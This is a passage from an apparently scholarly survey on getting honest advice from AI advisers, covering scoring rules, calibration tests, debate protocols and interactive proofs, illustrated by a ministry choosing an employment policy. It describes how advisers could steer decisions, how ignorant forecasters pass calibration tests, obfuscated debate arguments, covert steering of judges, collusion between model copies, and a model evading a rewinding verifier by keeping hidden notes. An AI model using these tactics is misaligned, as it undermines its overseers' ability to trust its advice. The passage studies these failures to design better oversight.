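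If the lottery gives every option some chance, the decision-maker can score the forecast for the option it picks and divide that score by the option's probability. The score for an option with a 1 per cent chance is therefore multiplied by 100. On average the expert earns the same as if every forecast had been tested, and so has no reason to steer the choice. Off-policy evaluation uses the same weights to correct for rarely chosen treatments.

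The decision-maker can make the chance of taking the wrong option as small as it likes, but Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the worst-case payment grows without limit as that chance shrinks. Suppose the ministry gives the recommended subsidy a 98 per cent chance of being chosen and each of 20 rivals a 0.1 per cent chance. If one point of score is worth 1,000 euros, the adviser could win or lose a million euros on a single forecast about a rival.

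The cost is much higher if some of the policies are disastrous. If one rival would cause a banking crisis costing 50 billion euros, a 0.1 per cent chance of adopting it has an expected cost of 50 million, half the ministry's annual budget. Few ministers would adopt that policy if the lottery picked it, and an adviser that expects them to back out has no reason to forecast the policy's results honestly. Leaving the policy out of the lottery has the same effect. The ministry would then be relying on an unrewarded forecast to conclude that the policy is disastrous.

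### Paying a share of the result

Another option is to pay the expert for good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse a decision-maker who always follows the expert's recommendation. They show that every payment scheme that rewards an honest recommendation amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result.

For example, the ministry could sell claims that each pay one euro for every 1,000 people on the unemployment register who are in work a year later. The first claim costs 50 cents, and each further claim costs one euro more than the last. Suppose 54,000 people would find work if the ministry spent nothing, and the adviser expects the subsidy to add 6,000 and training to add 4,000.

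| Policy recommended | Expected number in work | Value of each claim | Claims the adviser buys | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 60,000 | €60 | 60 | €1,800 |
| Training | 58,000 | €58 | 58 | €1,682 |

The adviser earns more by recommending the policy it believes is better, and the number of claims it buys shows how many people it expects to find work. The ministry doesn't have to estimate how many would have found work anyway, because that number is the same whichever policy it adopts.

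However, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decision-maker can learn nothing else about the outcome this way. If the ministry also paid for an accurate forecast of, say, the risk that employment falls, the adviser would have a reason to recommend policies whose risks are easy to predict. The ministry learns which policy the adviser thinks is best and what the adviser expects from it, but not what the adviser expects from the alternatives. The ministry therefore can't tell whether the adviser thinks the subsidy is much better than the alternatives or only slightly better.

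The scheme also requires a formula for the objective, and that formula may not include everything ministers care about. Hudson adds that the scheme can fail if the policy changes what the decision-maker wants or the decision-maker's ability to report the result honestly.

When there are several advisers, none of them must be able to profit from the policy going badly. The ministry therefore can't pay critics by letting them bet against the recommended policy, because a critic who had made such a bet would gain from steering the ministry towards a bad policy. The ministry also generally can't pay advisers according to how much they changed its mind. If two pieces of information lead an adviser to expect the same final result, the adviser must expect the same pay for reporting either, even if one overturns the ministry's plans and the other leaves them unchanged.

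### Two advisers in competition

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule and the deterministic choice, but uses two or more advisers. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. (Debate also sets two AI systems against each other, but a judge picks the winner there, while here the outcome does.)

In one version, the ministry acts on the most optimistic forecast it receives for each policy. Suppose two advisers both know that the subsidy has a 60 per cent chance of success and public works has a 5 per cent chance. The second adviser is honest.

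| What the first adviser reports | Policy adopted | First adviser's own score | Second adviser's score | First adviser's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Subsidy | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| The subsidy has no chance | Subsidy | −0.20 | 0.52 | −0.72 |
| Public works has a 90% chance | Public works | −0.54 | 0.91 | −1.45 |

An adviser scored alone would gain by steering the ministry towards the more predictable policy. Scoring it against an opponent removes this incentive, because a more predictable outcome raises both scores by the same amount.

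The proof has to rule out cases in which both advisers lie. Hudson first shows that every adviser expects to earn zero in any equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing only its own forecasts. If one adviser exaggerated a policy enough for it to displace the best one, another could earn more than zero by forecasting that policy honestly. The same is true if one understated the best policy, because another could forecast it honestly and see the ministry adopt it. Neither case is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, then, the ministry adopts the best policy and all the advisers are honest about it. They have no reason to lie about the rejected policies, but no strict reason to be accurate about them either. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that achieves this must be zero-sum.

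The ministry could use the same competition to search very large sets of alternatives. It splits the list in half, asks both advisers what would happen if it chose from each half, keeps the better half and repeats. A million policies would take about 20 rounds. Hudson shows that one comparison can be enough. An adviser first predicts which policy the search would end with, and the advisers then compare that policy with all the others as a group.

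A single comparison against everything else is close to what a ministry needs to check that a policy beats all alternatives. But the result assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities for every policy. The method elicits what the advisers believe without checking whether they are right. If both rely on the same faulty simulator, they will agree on the wrong policy and neither will lose anything. If their errors differ, acting on the more optimistic forecast tends to mean acting on an overestimate (the optimizer's curse), although Hudson argues that small errors would still lead to a nearly optimal choice.

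Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The training was designed to reward forecasters for influencing the decision. Without the zero-sum rule, forecasters became very accurate about whichever action was chosen, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions fell after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the rule, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

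In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate, and randomly disabled parts of the network to get two differing forecasts from it. Zero-sum training on these forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for influence did. This is some evidence that the method tolerates disagreement, but little evidence about how it handles advisers that are confidently wrong in the same way.

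### Scoring advice against other evidence

The ministry can also avoid the problem by scoring forecasts against something it will see whichever policy it adopts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a way to do this when the decision-maker has some private evidence about one of the options. Experts forecast what that evidence would show for each option, and their pay depends on those forecasts. Since the decision doesn't affect the experts' pay, the decision-maker can take the best option.

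In their simulations, the evidence is favourable two-thirds of the time for an option that would succeed and one-third of the time for one that would fail. An adviser that gives the subsidy a 60 per cent chance of success should therefore put the chance of favourable evidence at 53 per cent, and the ministry can calculate the 60 per cent from that forecast. With two options, learning agents trained in this way performed about as well as a statistical model that had all the agents' information.

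Noisy evidence weakens the incentive. Claiming that the subsidy had no chance would lower the forecast only from 53 to 33 per cent, and would reduce the adviser's average score by 0.08 points instead of 0.72. The evidence must also be independent of the experts' own information, given the true outcome. If the ministry's evidence is a survey of employers who want the subsidy, the adviser will score highest by predicting their bias.

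A decision-maker with no evidence of its own can get some from one expert by paying that expert a share of the profit. It can also get some from two experts by rewarding them when their reports agree, with a penalty for blind agreement. Both methods fail if the experts collude.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, deals with advisers that influence their own evaluation. This could easily happen if the ministry had a language model read the adviser's report and judge whether the policy had worked, since the report might persuade the model to use a flattering measure of success. Della Penna's rule is that a report may influence the decision, but the evidence used to pay its author must come from elsewhere, such as audits, measured outcomes or other advisers' reports. Honest advice remains the most profitable if

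γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more reward the adviser gets for honesty than for dishonesty when the evaluation is fully independent, D is the adviser's own stake in the decision, and L is how much its reward can vary with the evaluation. The term ε measures how far the adviser's report can shift the evaluation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

Suppose honesty is worth γ = 1,000 euros, the adviser's stake is 600 and its pay can vary by L = 5,000. If ε is 0.03, the right-hand side is 900 and the condition holds. If ε is 0.05, the right-hand side is 1,100 and honesty is no longer guaranteed. Doubling the adviser's pay would restore the guarantee, because γ would rise to 2,000 and the right-hand side to only 1,600. But if ε is 0.1, no increase in pay is enough, because γ and 2Lε are equal and rise together. Higher pay can therefore outweigh the adviser's stake only if the adviser can't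 sway the evaluator too easily.

### What a trained model pursues

These results describe an adviser that maximises its expected score. A human consultant may come close to doing this if the payments are large. An AI model has no obvious use for money, so a scoring rule affects it mainly through training, in which developers adjust the model towards behaviour that scored well.

Training on a proper score makes honest forecasts more likely, but the model may learn something else that scored equally well. For example, if the training data use official evaluations to measure success, the model may learn to predict what evaluators will conclude instead of what the policy will do. The ministry sees only one national outcome a year, far too few to train on, so the adviser would have to learn from other cases and might behave differently when it advises on a real decision.

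Hudson describes several ways in which a model could start manipulating decisions even if nobody trained it to. It might compare possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. Commercial competition might favour models whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable. A model trained only on past events, which it could not influence, might start influencing events once it can. The toy experiment doesn't test whether any of these happens, because its training rewarded manipulation directly.

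The theorems are still useful to developers because they identify rewards that would teach a model to manipulate. But they can't guarantee that a model trained with a better reward will be honest. A model whose goals depend on which policy the government adopts might give dishonest advice to influence that choice, even if doing so lowers its score.

### What a track record shows

Whatever an adviser's aims, the ministry can compare the adviser's past forecasts with what happened. The usual test is calibration. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) gives the example of an expert who forecasts whether unemployment will rise. In the periods when the expert put the chance at 40 per cent, unemployment should have risen about 40 per cent of the time.

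Calibration is only part of accuracy. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) describes a classic result that splits the Brier score, an average error in which lower is better, into calibration and refinement parts. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate occasions on which the event happens from those on which it doesn't. Suppose an adviser gave a 40 per cent chance of higher unemployment in each of ten quarters, and it rose in six. In the simplest version of the score, the average squared error is 0.28, of which (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04 comes from poor calibration and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 from poor refinement. If the adviser had said 60 per cent every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts still wouldn't have distinguished the quarters in which unemployment rose from those in which it didn't.

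Foster and Hart also prove that calibrated forecasts guarantee "no regret" to someone who always makes the best decision given the forecast. Regret in their setting is measured once the state of the world is known, when one can calculate what any other decision would have earned. For example, a person who carried an umbrella on a dry day knows what leaving it at home would have been like. The ministry can't make that calculation for the policies it passed over, so "no regret" in this sense is not the guarantee it wants.

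### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, Nature can keep the forecasts badly calibrated by making unemployment fall whenever the forecast probability of a rise is 50 per cent or more, and making it rise otherwise. But Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who picks some forecasts at random can become calibrated in the long run whatever Nature does.

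One method works as follows:

1. Allow only the forecasts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. For each, keep count of whether the event has happened more or less often than forecast.
2. The event can't have happened too rarely after forecasts of 0, or too often after forecasts of 100. So unless some forecast has been exactly right so far, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the event happened too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one.
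3. Choose between those two at random, with odds that balance their accumulated errors. Whatever happens next, the expected effects on the two errors nearly cancel.

A finer list of forecasts makes the remaining error as small as one likes. Nothing in the method uses any knowledge of unemployment.

Stricter tests don't solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass many tests that rarely reject correct forecasts. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that depends only on the sequence of forecasts and outcomes and that a true expert always passes. The test must also meet a mild mathematical condition, which any practical test would.

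Feinberg and Stewart explain that such results rest on minimax arguments. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could pass by reporting the true probabilities. In games of this kind, randomising is as good as knowing the opponent's strategy in advance, so some random strategy passes whatever Nature does. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, notes that the forecaster needs to know the test but nothing about how the data arise.

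*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't pass and that rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Besides a running series of forecasts, tests of this kind require forecasts that depend on data nobody has seen yet, such as the chance that unemployment will rise next year if it falls this year. A human expert could never list all of these, but an overseer could come closer by freezing an AI adviser and asking it for forecasts under thousands of invented histories.

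### Comparing several forecasters

Feinberg and Stewart expose an ignorant forecaster in another way, by testing it alongside others. Their cross-calibration test groups periods by the combination of forecasts the experts gave. If one expert keeps putting the chance of higher unemployment at 40 per cent in periods when another puts it at 30, at least one of them must fail, because unemployment can't have risen in both 40 and 30 per cent of those periods.

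A true expert, who knows the real probabilities, is certain to pass in the long run whatever the other experts do. An ignorant expert tested alongside a true one can pass only by staying close to the true probabilities in all but finitely many periods, so it will almost always fail. The exceptions form a set of possible worlds that is small in a topological sense, which doesn't necessarily make them improbable.

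The guarantee is weaker if none of the experts knows the truth. In that case, a stricter version of the test prevents two ignorant experts from both passing, again with rare exceptions, but one may still pass and the test may reject some true experts. The experts must also randomise independently, because if they coordinate, they can act as one forecaster and pass together. Two copies of the same AI model, or two models trained on much the same data, might agree without planning to.

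### An adviser that makes a few large recommendations

These theorems concern records that can grow without limit. Feinberg and Stewart note that an ignorant expert would probably fail their test within a finite time, but there may be no fixed limit on how long it takes. A ministry that adopts one major policy a year has a simpler problem, which is that it sees too few results. An adviser that claims each of its recommendations has an 80 per cent chance of meeting its target, when the true figure is 60 per cent, still has about a one in six chance of meeting at least eight targets out of ten. Reliably telling the two success rates apart would take around 40 recommendations, or 40 years.

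An ignorant forecaster needs a strategy designed for the test in order to pass it, so the impossibility results don't imply that good records are usually fake. The method for passing a calibration test may also produce forecasts that do little to separate good years from bad. The ministry can guard against such forecasts by comparing the adviser's Brier score with those of other forecasters on the same questions. It can also ask for many smaller forecasts, such as monthly hiring in each region, to build up a record more quickly. That record is stronger evidence about similar forecasts than about the effect of a policy the country has never tried.

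Even an endless record would cover only the policies that governments adopted. Suppose two advisers always make the same correct predictions about the policy in force, but one believes that public works would have created twice as many jobs and the other that they would have created none. The two will have identical scores and pass every test of calibration and cross-calibration, so the ministry can't tell from their records which is right about public works.

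## Debate and interactive proofs: what the theory guarantees

Because a track record can't show which of two AI advisers is right about public works, the ministry can have them debate before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. The adviser opposing the recommended policy names one alternative, and the two can then narrow the comparison to a single disputed step.

### From every alternative to one fact

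*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two debaters. Each gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Irving and colleagues hope that a model trained by playing this game against itself will learn that honesty wins. That depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which they treat as an open empirical question.

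"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, but the judge can't tell from this whether somewhere better exists. Bob then says Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, the debate needs only these two moves. Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best destination, because Bob could beat any other choice by naming a better one.

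Ranking two destinations may itself take some argument. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Nobody lists every relevant factor, such as the beaches or the weather in February. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

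In a debate about the ministry's 100 million euros, the adviser might claim that the wage subsidy is the best use of the money, and the opponent might propose training, which adds 4,000 jobs. The adviser answers that the subsidy adds 6,000, because deadweight is 70 per cent. Its evidence is an earlier scheme that chose applicants by lottery. A year later, 50 per cent of the winners were in work, compared with 35 per cent of the 16,000 losers, which is 70 per cent of the winners' rate. The opponent replies that the losers' rate should be 45 per cent, because the ministry lost track of people who found work in other regions. Deadweight would then be 90 per cent, and the subsidy would add only 2,000 jobs.

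The two sides now disagree about how many of the losers found work. The adviser says 5,600 and the opponent says 7,200. To settle this, the adviser splits the list of losers in two and gives a count for each half. If the adviser's total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count to split next. After 14 rounds one person is left, and the judge checks whether that person's tax records show any wages. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

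### What perfect debaters could settle

Even if a computer can score any policy quickly, a true claim that one policy scores at least as high as every alternative may have no short proof. In a debate, an opponent instead tries to name a better policy. If the opponent were certain to find one whenever one existed, its failure to do so would prove the claim.

Longer debates can settle harder questions. The question "Is there a subsidy that raises employment whatever employers do in response?" takes two moves, because the adviser names a subsidy and the opponent names the most damaging response. If the government can then adjust the rules and employers can respond again, the debate needs two more moves. Irving and colleagues show that perfect debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A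 judge who can only check a proposed answer can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

Debate can settle what a simulated economy will look like after a million steps. The adviser states the final result and the state of the economy halfway through, and the opponent picks the half that contains the mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left to check. This works only if the simulation involves no chance. If chance is involved, the adviser can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

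The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob gives the position of one step he thinks is wrong. The judge reads that position, then checks the step against its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

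### Limiting the honest side's work

Those results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. A real opponent might fail to name a better policy because finding one is too hard, and a dishonest debater might win by making arguments that take more computation to refute than the honest debater can do.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) solved part of this problem. In its protocols, an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to work through the argument itself, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the protocol treats as a black box. The oracle could also be a database or a sensor.

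In the simplest version, Alice writes out the complete argument. Wherever it needs an answer from a human, she fills in the answer she expects. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Because human judgements vary, another version allows the oracle's answers to be partly random. Alice states a probability at each step, and the debaters then draw the outcome using a random number that both help generate, so neither can control the result. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice excludes a study and claims there is a three-quarters chance that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw.

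The number of judgements in this version grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the oracle. If the probability of any oracle answer changes by at most δ, the conclusion's probability changes by less than Kδ. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples.

A bigger obstacle is that Alice has to write out her whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument humans can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Claims that no alternative is better are especially likely to have this problem, since the obvious way to argue for one completely is to score every alternative. For a policy with 50 yes-or-no provisions, that would mean more than a quadrillion scores.

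### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by expanding only the part in dispute, as they did with the list of jobseekers. But the honest debater then has to know which part is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they tested debate with human debaters and judges, dishonest debaters could often build long arguments with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

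A simple example comes from cryptography. A computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding its divisors, and much of modern encryption relies on those divisors being hard to find. A dishonest debater who claims that such a number is prime can split the possible divisors into two ranges and say that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of the ranges contains a divisor but can't tell which.

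Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that finding divisors is much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about the physics questions in their tests, where dishonest arguments of this kind looked much like honest ones.

The same trick works for policies. Suppose one of the quadrillion versions of a policy beats the recommended one, and the opponent has good reason to think so but can't find it. The adviser splits the versions into those with a hiring bonus and those without, and claims that neither group contains anything better. The adviser then splits whichever group the opponent disputes by the next provision, and so on through the other 49. If the opponent can only guess which group to dispute, the chance that the debate ends at the better version is less than one in a quadrillion. The judge would see almost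 the same debate if the recommended policy were the best.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if checking parts of it at random would expose a flaw. The argument must therefore either be fairly short or stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

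Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier task. It no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The protocol works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for whether they are true.
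3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that claim down in the same way, and the debate continues until a human can judge the claim directly.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability was, but loses if she misjudges whether it was too high or too low. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice can recover her losses once Bob's probabilities are checked against a human judgement.

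A debater can't gain much from a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into five parts, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part an 80 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, in which case Bob's estimate will be only 20 percentage points off. If she uses the same trick again in the next round, his error falls to about 4 points.

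Bob needs more computing power than Alice for this. The proven bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each step. That factor is 512 for three parts and 32,768 for five, so the method suits arguments whose steps each have only a few parts.

An honest Alice can also lose with a correct argument, because Bob may give low probabilities to many of its parts. To be sure of winning, she needs an argument that she can support at every level and that is ρ-stable. This means that if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. (The original 2025 definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

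For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 20 of its parts to be true has a ρ of 20.

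The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. Its guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, which is useful for training an AI but less reassuring for a ministry choosing a single national policy.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise he randomly picks a part to dispute, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

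Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a question support her, but fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support her, so checking one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob can win by pointing it out.

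In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. If the argument has d levels, one run has a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ of exposing a false claim, so the debaters have to repeat it somewhat more than ρᵈ times. With 99 papers or claims at each of three levels and a ρ of 4, ρᵈ is 64, while the complete argument has 970,299 parts at its lowest level. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

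### Proofs from a single untrusted AI

All these debates need one side to argue for the truth. If both debaters are copies of a model that favors the subsidy for reasons of its own, both may avoid exposing a flaw in the case for it.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second debater. They use an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weaker verifier. Their main condition is that the result must be ε-robust, meaning that it stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. One version works as follows:

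1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question it put to the oracle, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't alter the record later.
3. It proves that the computation gives the claimed result if the recorded answers are used.
4. The verifier picks some entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

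If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong. When ε is 1 per cent, 300 random checks have less than a 5 per cent chance of missing all the errors, whether the record has ten thousand entries or ten million.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no method of this kind can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

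*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) makes these proofs more efficient by having the verifier save an AI model's state and restore it later. The verifier asks a question, rewinds the model to the saved state and asks the next one. The model can't adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones, because it has no memory of them. This replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, but it fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

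The table compares how many questions the overseer has to put to the oracle.

| Method | Main conditions | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | One honest debater, complete written argument | A constant number |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying answers | The same, with sensitivity K | Proportional to K² |
| Debate with objections to sensitivity | One honest debater, stability ρ at each of d levels | Somewhat more than ρᵈ |
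| Single prover, without cryptography | ε-robust result | About m/ε, for m layers of questions that depend on earlier answers |
| Single prover, with cryptography | ε-robust result, prover with limited computing power | About 1/ε |
| Single prover, algebraic oracle | Oracle that follows a simple polynomial, prover with limited computing power | 1 |
| Rewindable prover | ε-robust result, no memory outside the rewind | About 1/ε |

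The method that needs only one question could suit a fixed database, such as the ministry's employment records, because a standard technique extends any database into a polynomial. It wouldn't suit human judgement, which has no such structure.

Guan and colleagues tested their method on a task in which an image classifier, serving as the oracle, is run on many partial views of a handwritten digit and the majority result decides. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the verifier's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. In the larger tests, the prover did about 60 times the work of computing the answer directly.

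This shows that the protocol runs, but the task was easy because the researchers had selected images with robust results. A typical result would survive changes to about 30 per cent of the answers. Verifying a result that survives changes to only 1 per cent would take about 2,800 questions at the same level of certainty. Guan and colleagues also point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself.

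### When no oracle can answer the last question

Each guarantee assumes that the oracle can answer the final question in the dispute. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The debate about training ended with one person's tax records because the ministry had run a lottery. Suppose the opponent had instead named public works, which the ministry has never tried. The debaters might narrow their dispute to how many people in one town would have found jobs that way. The judge would have no records to check, because those jobs never existed. Even if the debaters narrowed the question to a single jobseeker, the outcome would still be counterfactual.

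The ministry can use something else as the oracle, but this changes what the debate proves. If a simulator answers the last question, the debate can show only that the subsidy is best in the simulator. If a panel of economists answers it, the debate can show what the panel would conclude if it examined every step, and that conclusion would reflect any mistakes its members share. A randomised trial comes closest to a real oracle for such questions, but only for the policies it tested.

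Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) left open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. Robust arguments can tolerate a limited share of wrong answers, but not an oracle that overestimates the effect of every untried policy, because most of its answers about those policies may be wrong.

### When the ranking depends on one estimate

Even with a good oracle, many policy arguments fail the robustness condition. Suppose a government is choosing between public investment and tax cuts. The adviser's case for investment uses 1,000 facts about projects and costs, plus one estimate of the fiscal multiplier, the rise in national output for each extra euro of public spending. If a euro of tax cuts adds 0.9 euros of output, investment is the better choice if the multiplier is 1.2, but not if it is 0.6.

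Changing one of the 1,001 answers, or about 0.1 per cent, would reverse this ranking. If the verifier checked 300 answers at random, it would miss the multiplier about 70 per cent of the time. The government could check the multiplier deliberately, but it would then need a reliable answer to a question that economists dispute.

In the debate Li and colleagues designed, the opponent could win by showing that the argument depends on a single estimate. The government would then reject the case for investment even if the multiplier really was 1.2. The case for the ministry's subsidy has the same weakness, because the subsidy no longer beats training if deadweight is above 80 per cent.

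Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making a computation more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps if their mistakes are independent, which is unlikely for economists who rely on the same national statistics.

Separate evidence works better. Suppose the ministry runs lottery trials in 12 regions and will adopt the subsidy if deadweight is below 80 per cent in most of them. If the adviser reports that it was in nine, at least three of those results would have to be wrong for the claim of a majority to be false. The argument therefore has a ρ of 3, and checking one of the nine at random would have at least a one in three chance of exposing a false claim. The ministry would have to pay for 12 trials for this protection.

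### Winning honestly for another purpose

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can often win with many different true arguments and may choose among them to serve another aim. For example, a debater that favours the construction industry could argue correctly for the subsidy but take every example from building firms, leaving ministers more sympathetic to those firms than the evidence justifies.

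In the version of doubly-efficient debate where the oracle's answers vary, the judge has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities, so Alice can shade each one slightly without losing. Each change reveals very little, but the total information she can convey about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A partial remedy is to have the opponent look for errors that persist over several rounds. This analysis measures information in a mathematical model, so it doesn't show how far such choices would sway a real minister.

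### What a debate can still expose

A debate can be useful even when nobody can answer the counterfactual question, because the opponent can still argue that the adviser is overconfident. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified.

Suppose the adviser claims, from a year of records, that subsidising everyone instead of nobody would raise employment by 20 percentage points. The opponent replies that the same records fit any effect from −38 to +62 points, the range that partial identification gave earlier. For each end of the range, it describes a possible set of outcomes, and the judge can confirm with simple arithmetic that both sets fit the records. The adviser then has to state the assumption behind its figure, which is that people who took the subsidy and people who didn't were equally employable.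 The remaining dispute is whether the ministry has evidence for that assumption, which the judge can check.

The judge's instructions have to reward pleading ignorance neither too much nor too little. If pleading ignorance always won, debates would be useless, and overseers would soon notice. But they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if the opponent failed to show this.

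Debate also has difficulty with evidence made up of many weak pieces, because it follows one line of argument and a judge may dismiss the whole case when one piece turns out to be weak. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack it only if the stated confidence is too high. They say this needs testing because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

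Under this kind of pressure, an adviser that first claimed the subsidy beats all alternatives might end up defending only the claim that it beats training if deadweight is below 80 per cent. The ministry can then run a trial to measure deadweight before it commits the whole budget.

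## Debate and prover-verifier training: what experiments found

The guarantees for debate assume that the debaters argue as well as possible and that the judge decides the last disputed step correctly. Experiments test how closely language models and real judges meet these assumptions. Most compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. A ministry with one AI adviser already uses consultancy, so the comparison shows what it might gain by adding an opposing adviser.

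### Debaters who have read what the judge has not

The clearest early successes came from reading tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about a passage that a weaker judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judges more than consultancy, and it helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. A debater can win by quoting the sentence in the passage that contradicts its opponent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. So some of the gain probably came from finding evidence rather than weighing arguments better.

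Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people already had opinions about. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false, both citing sources the researchers supplied, and the judge could question them over three rounds. In the consultancy version, only one copy argued, for a randomly chosen side.

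Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. After consultancy, accuracy was 60.0 per cent, slightly lower than before. Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views, who became less accurate after a consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

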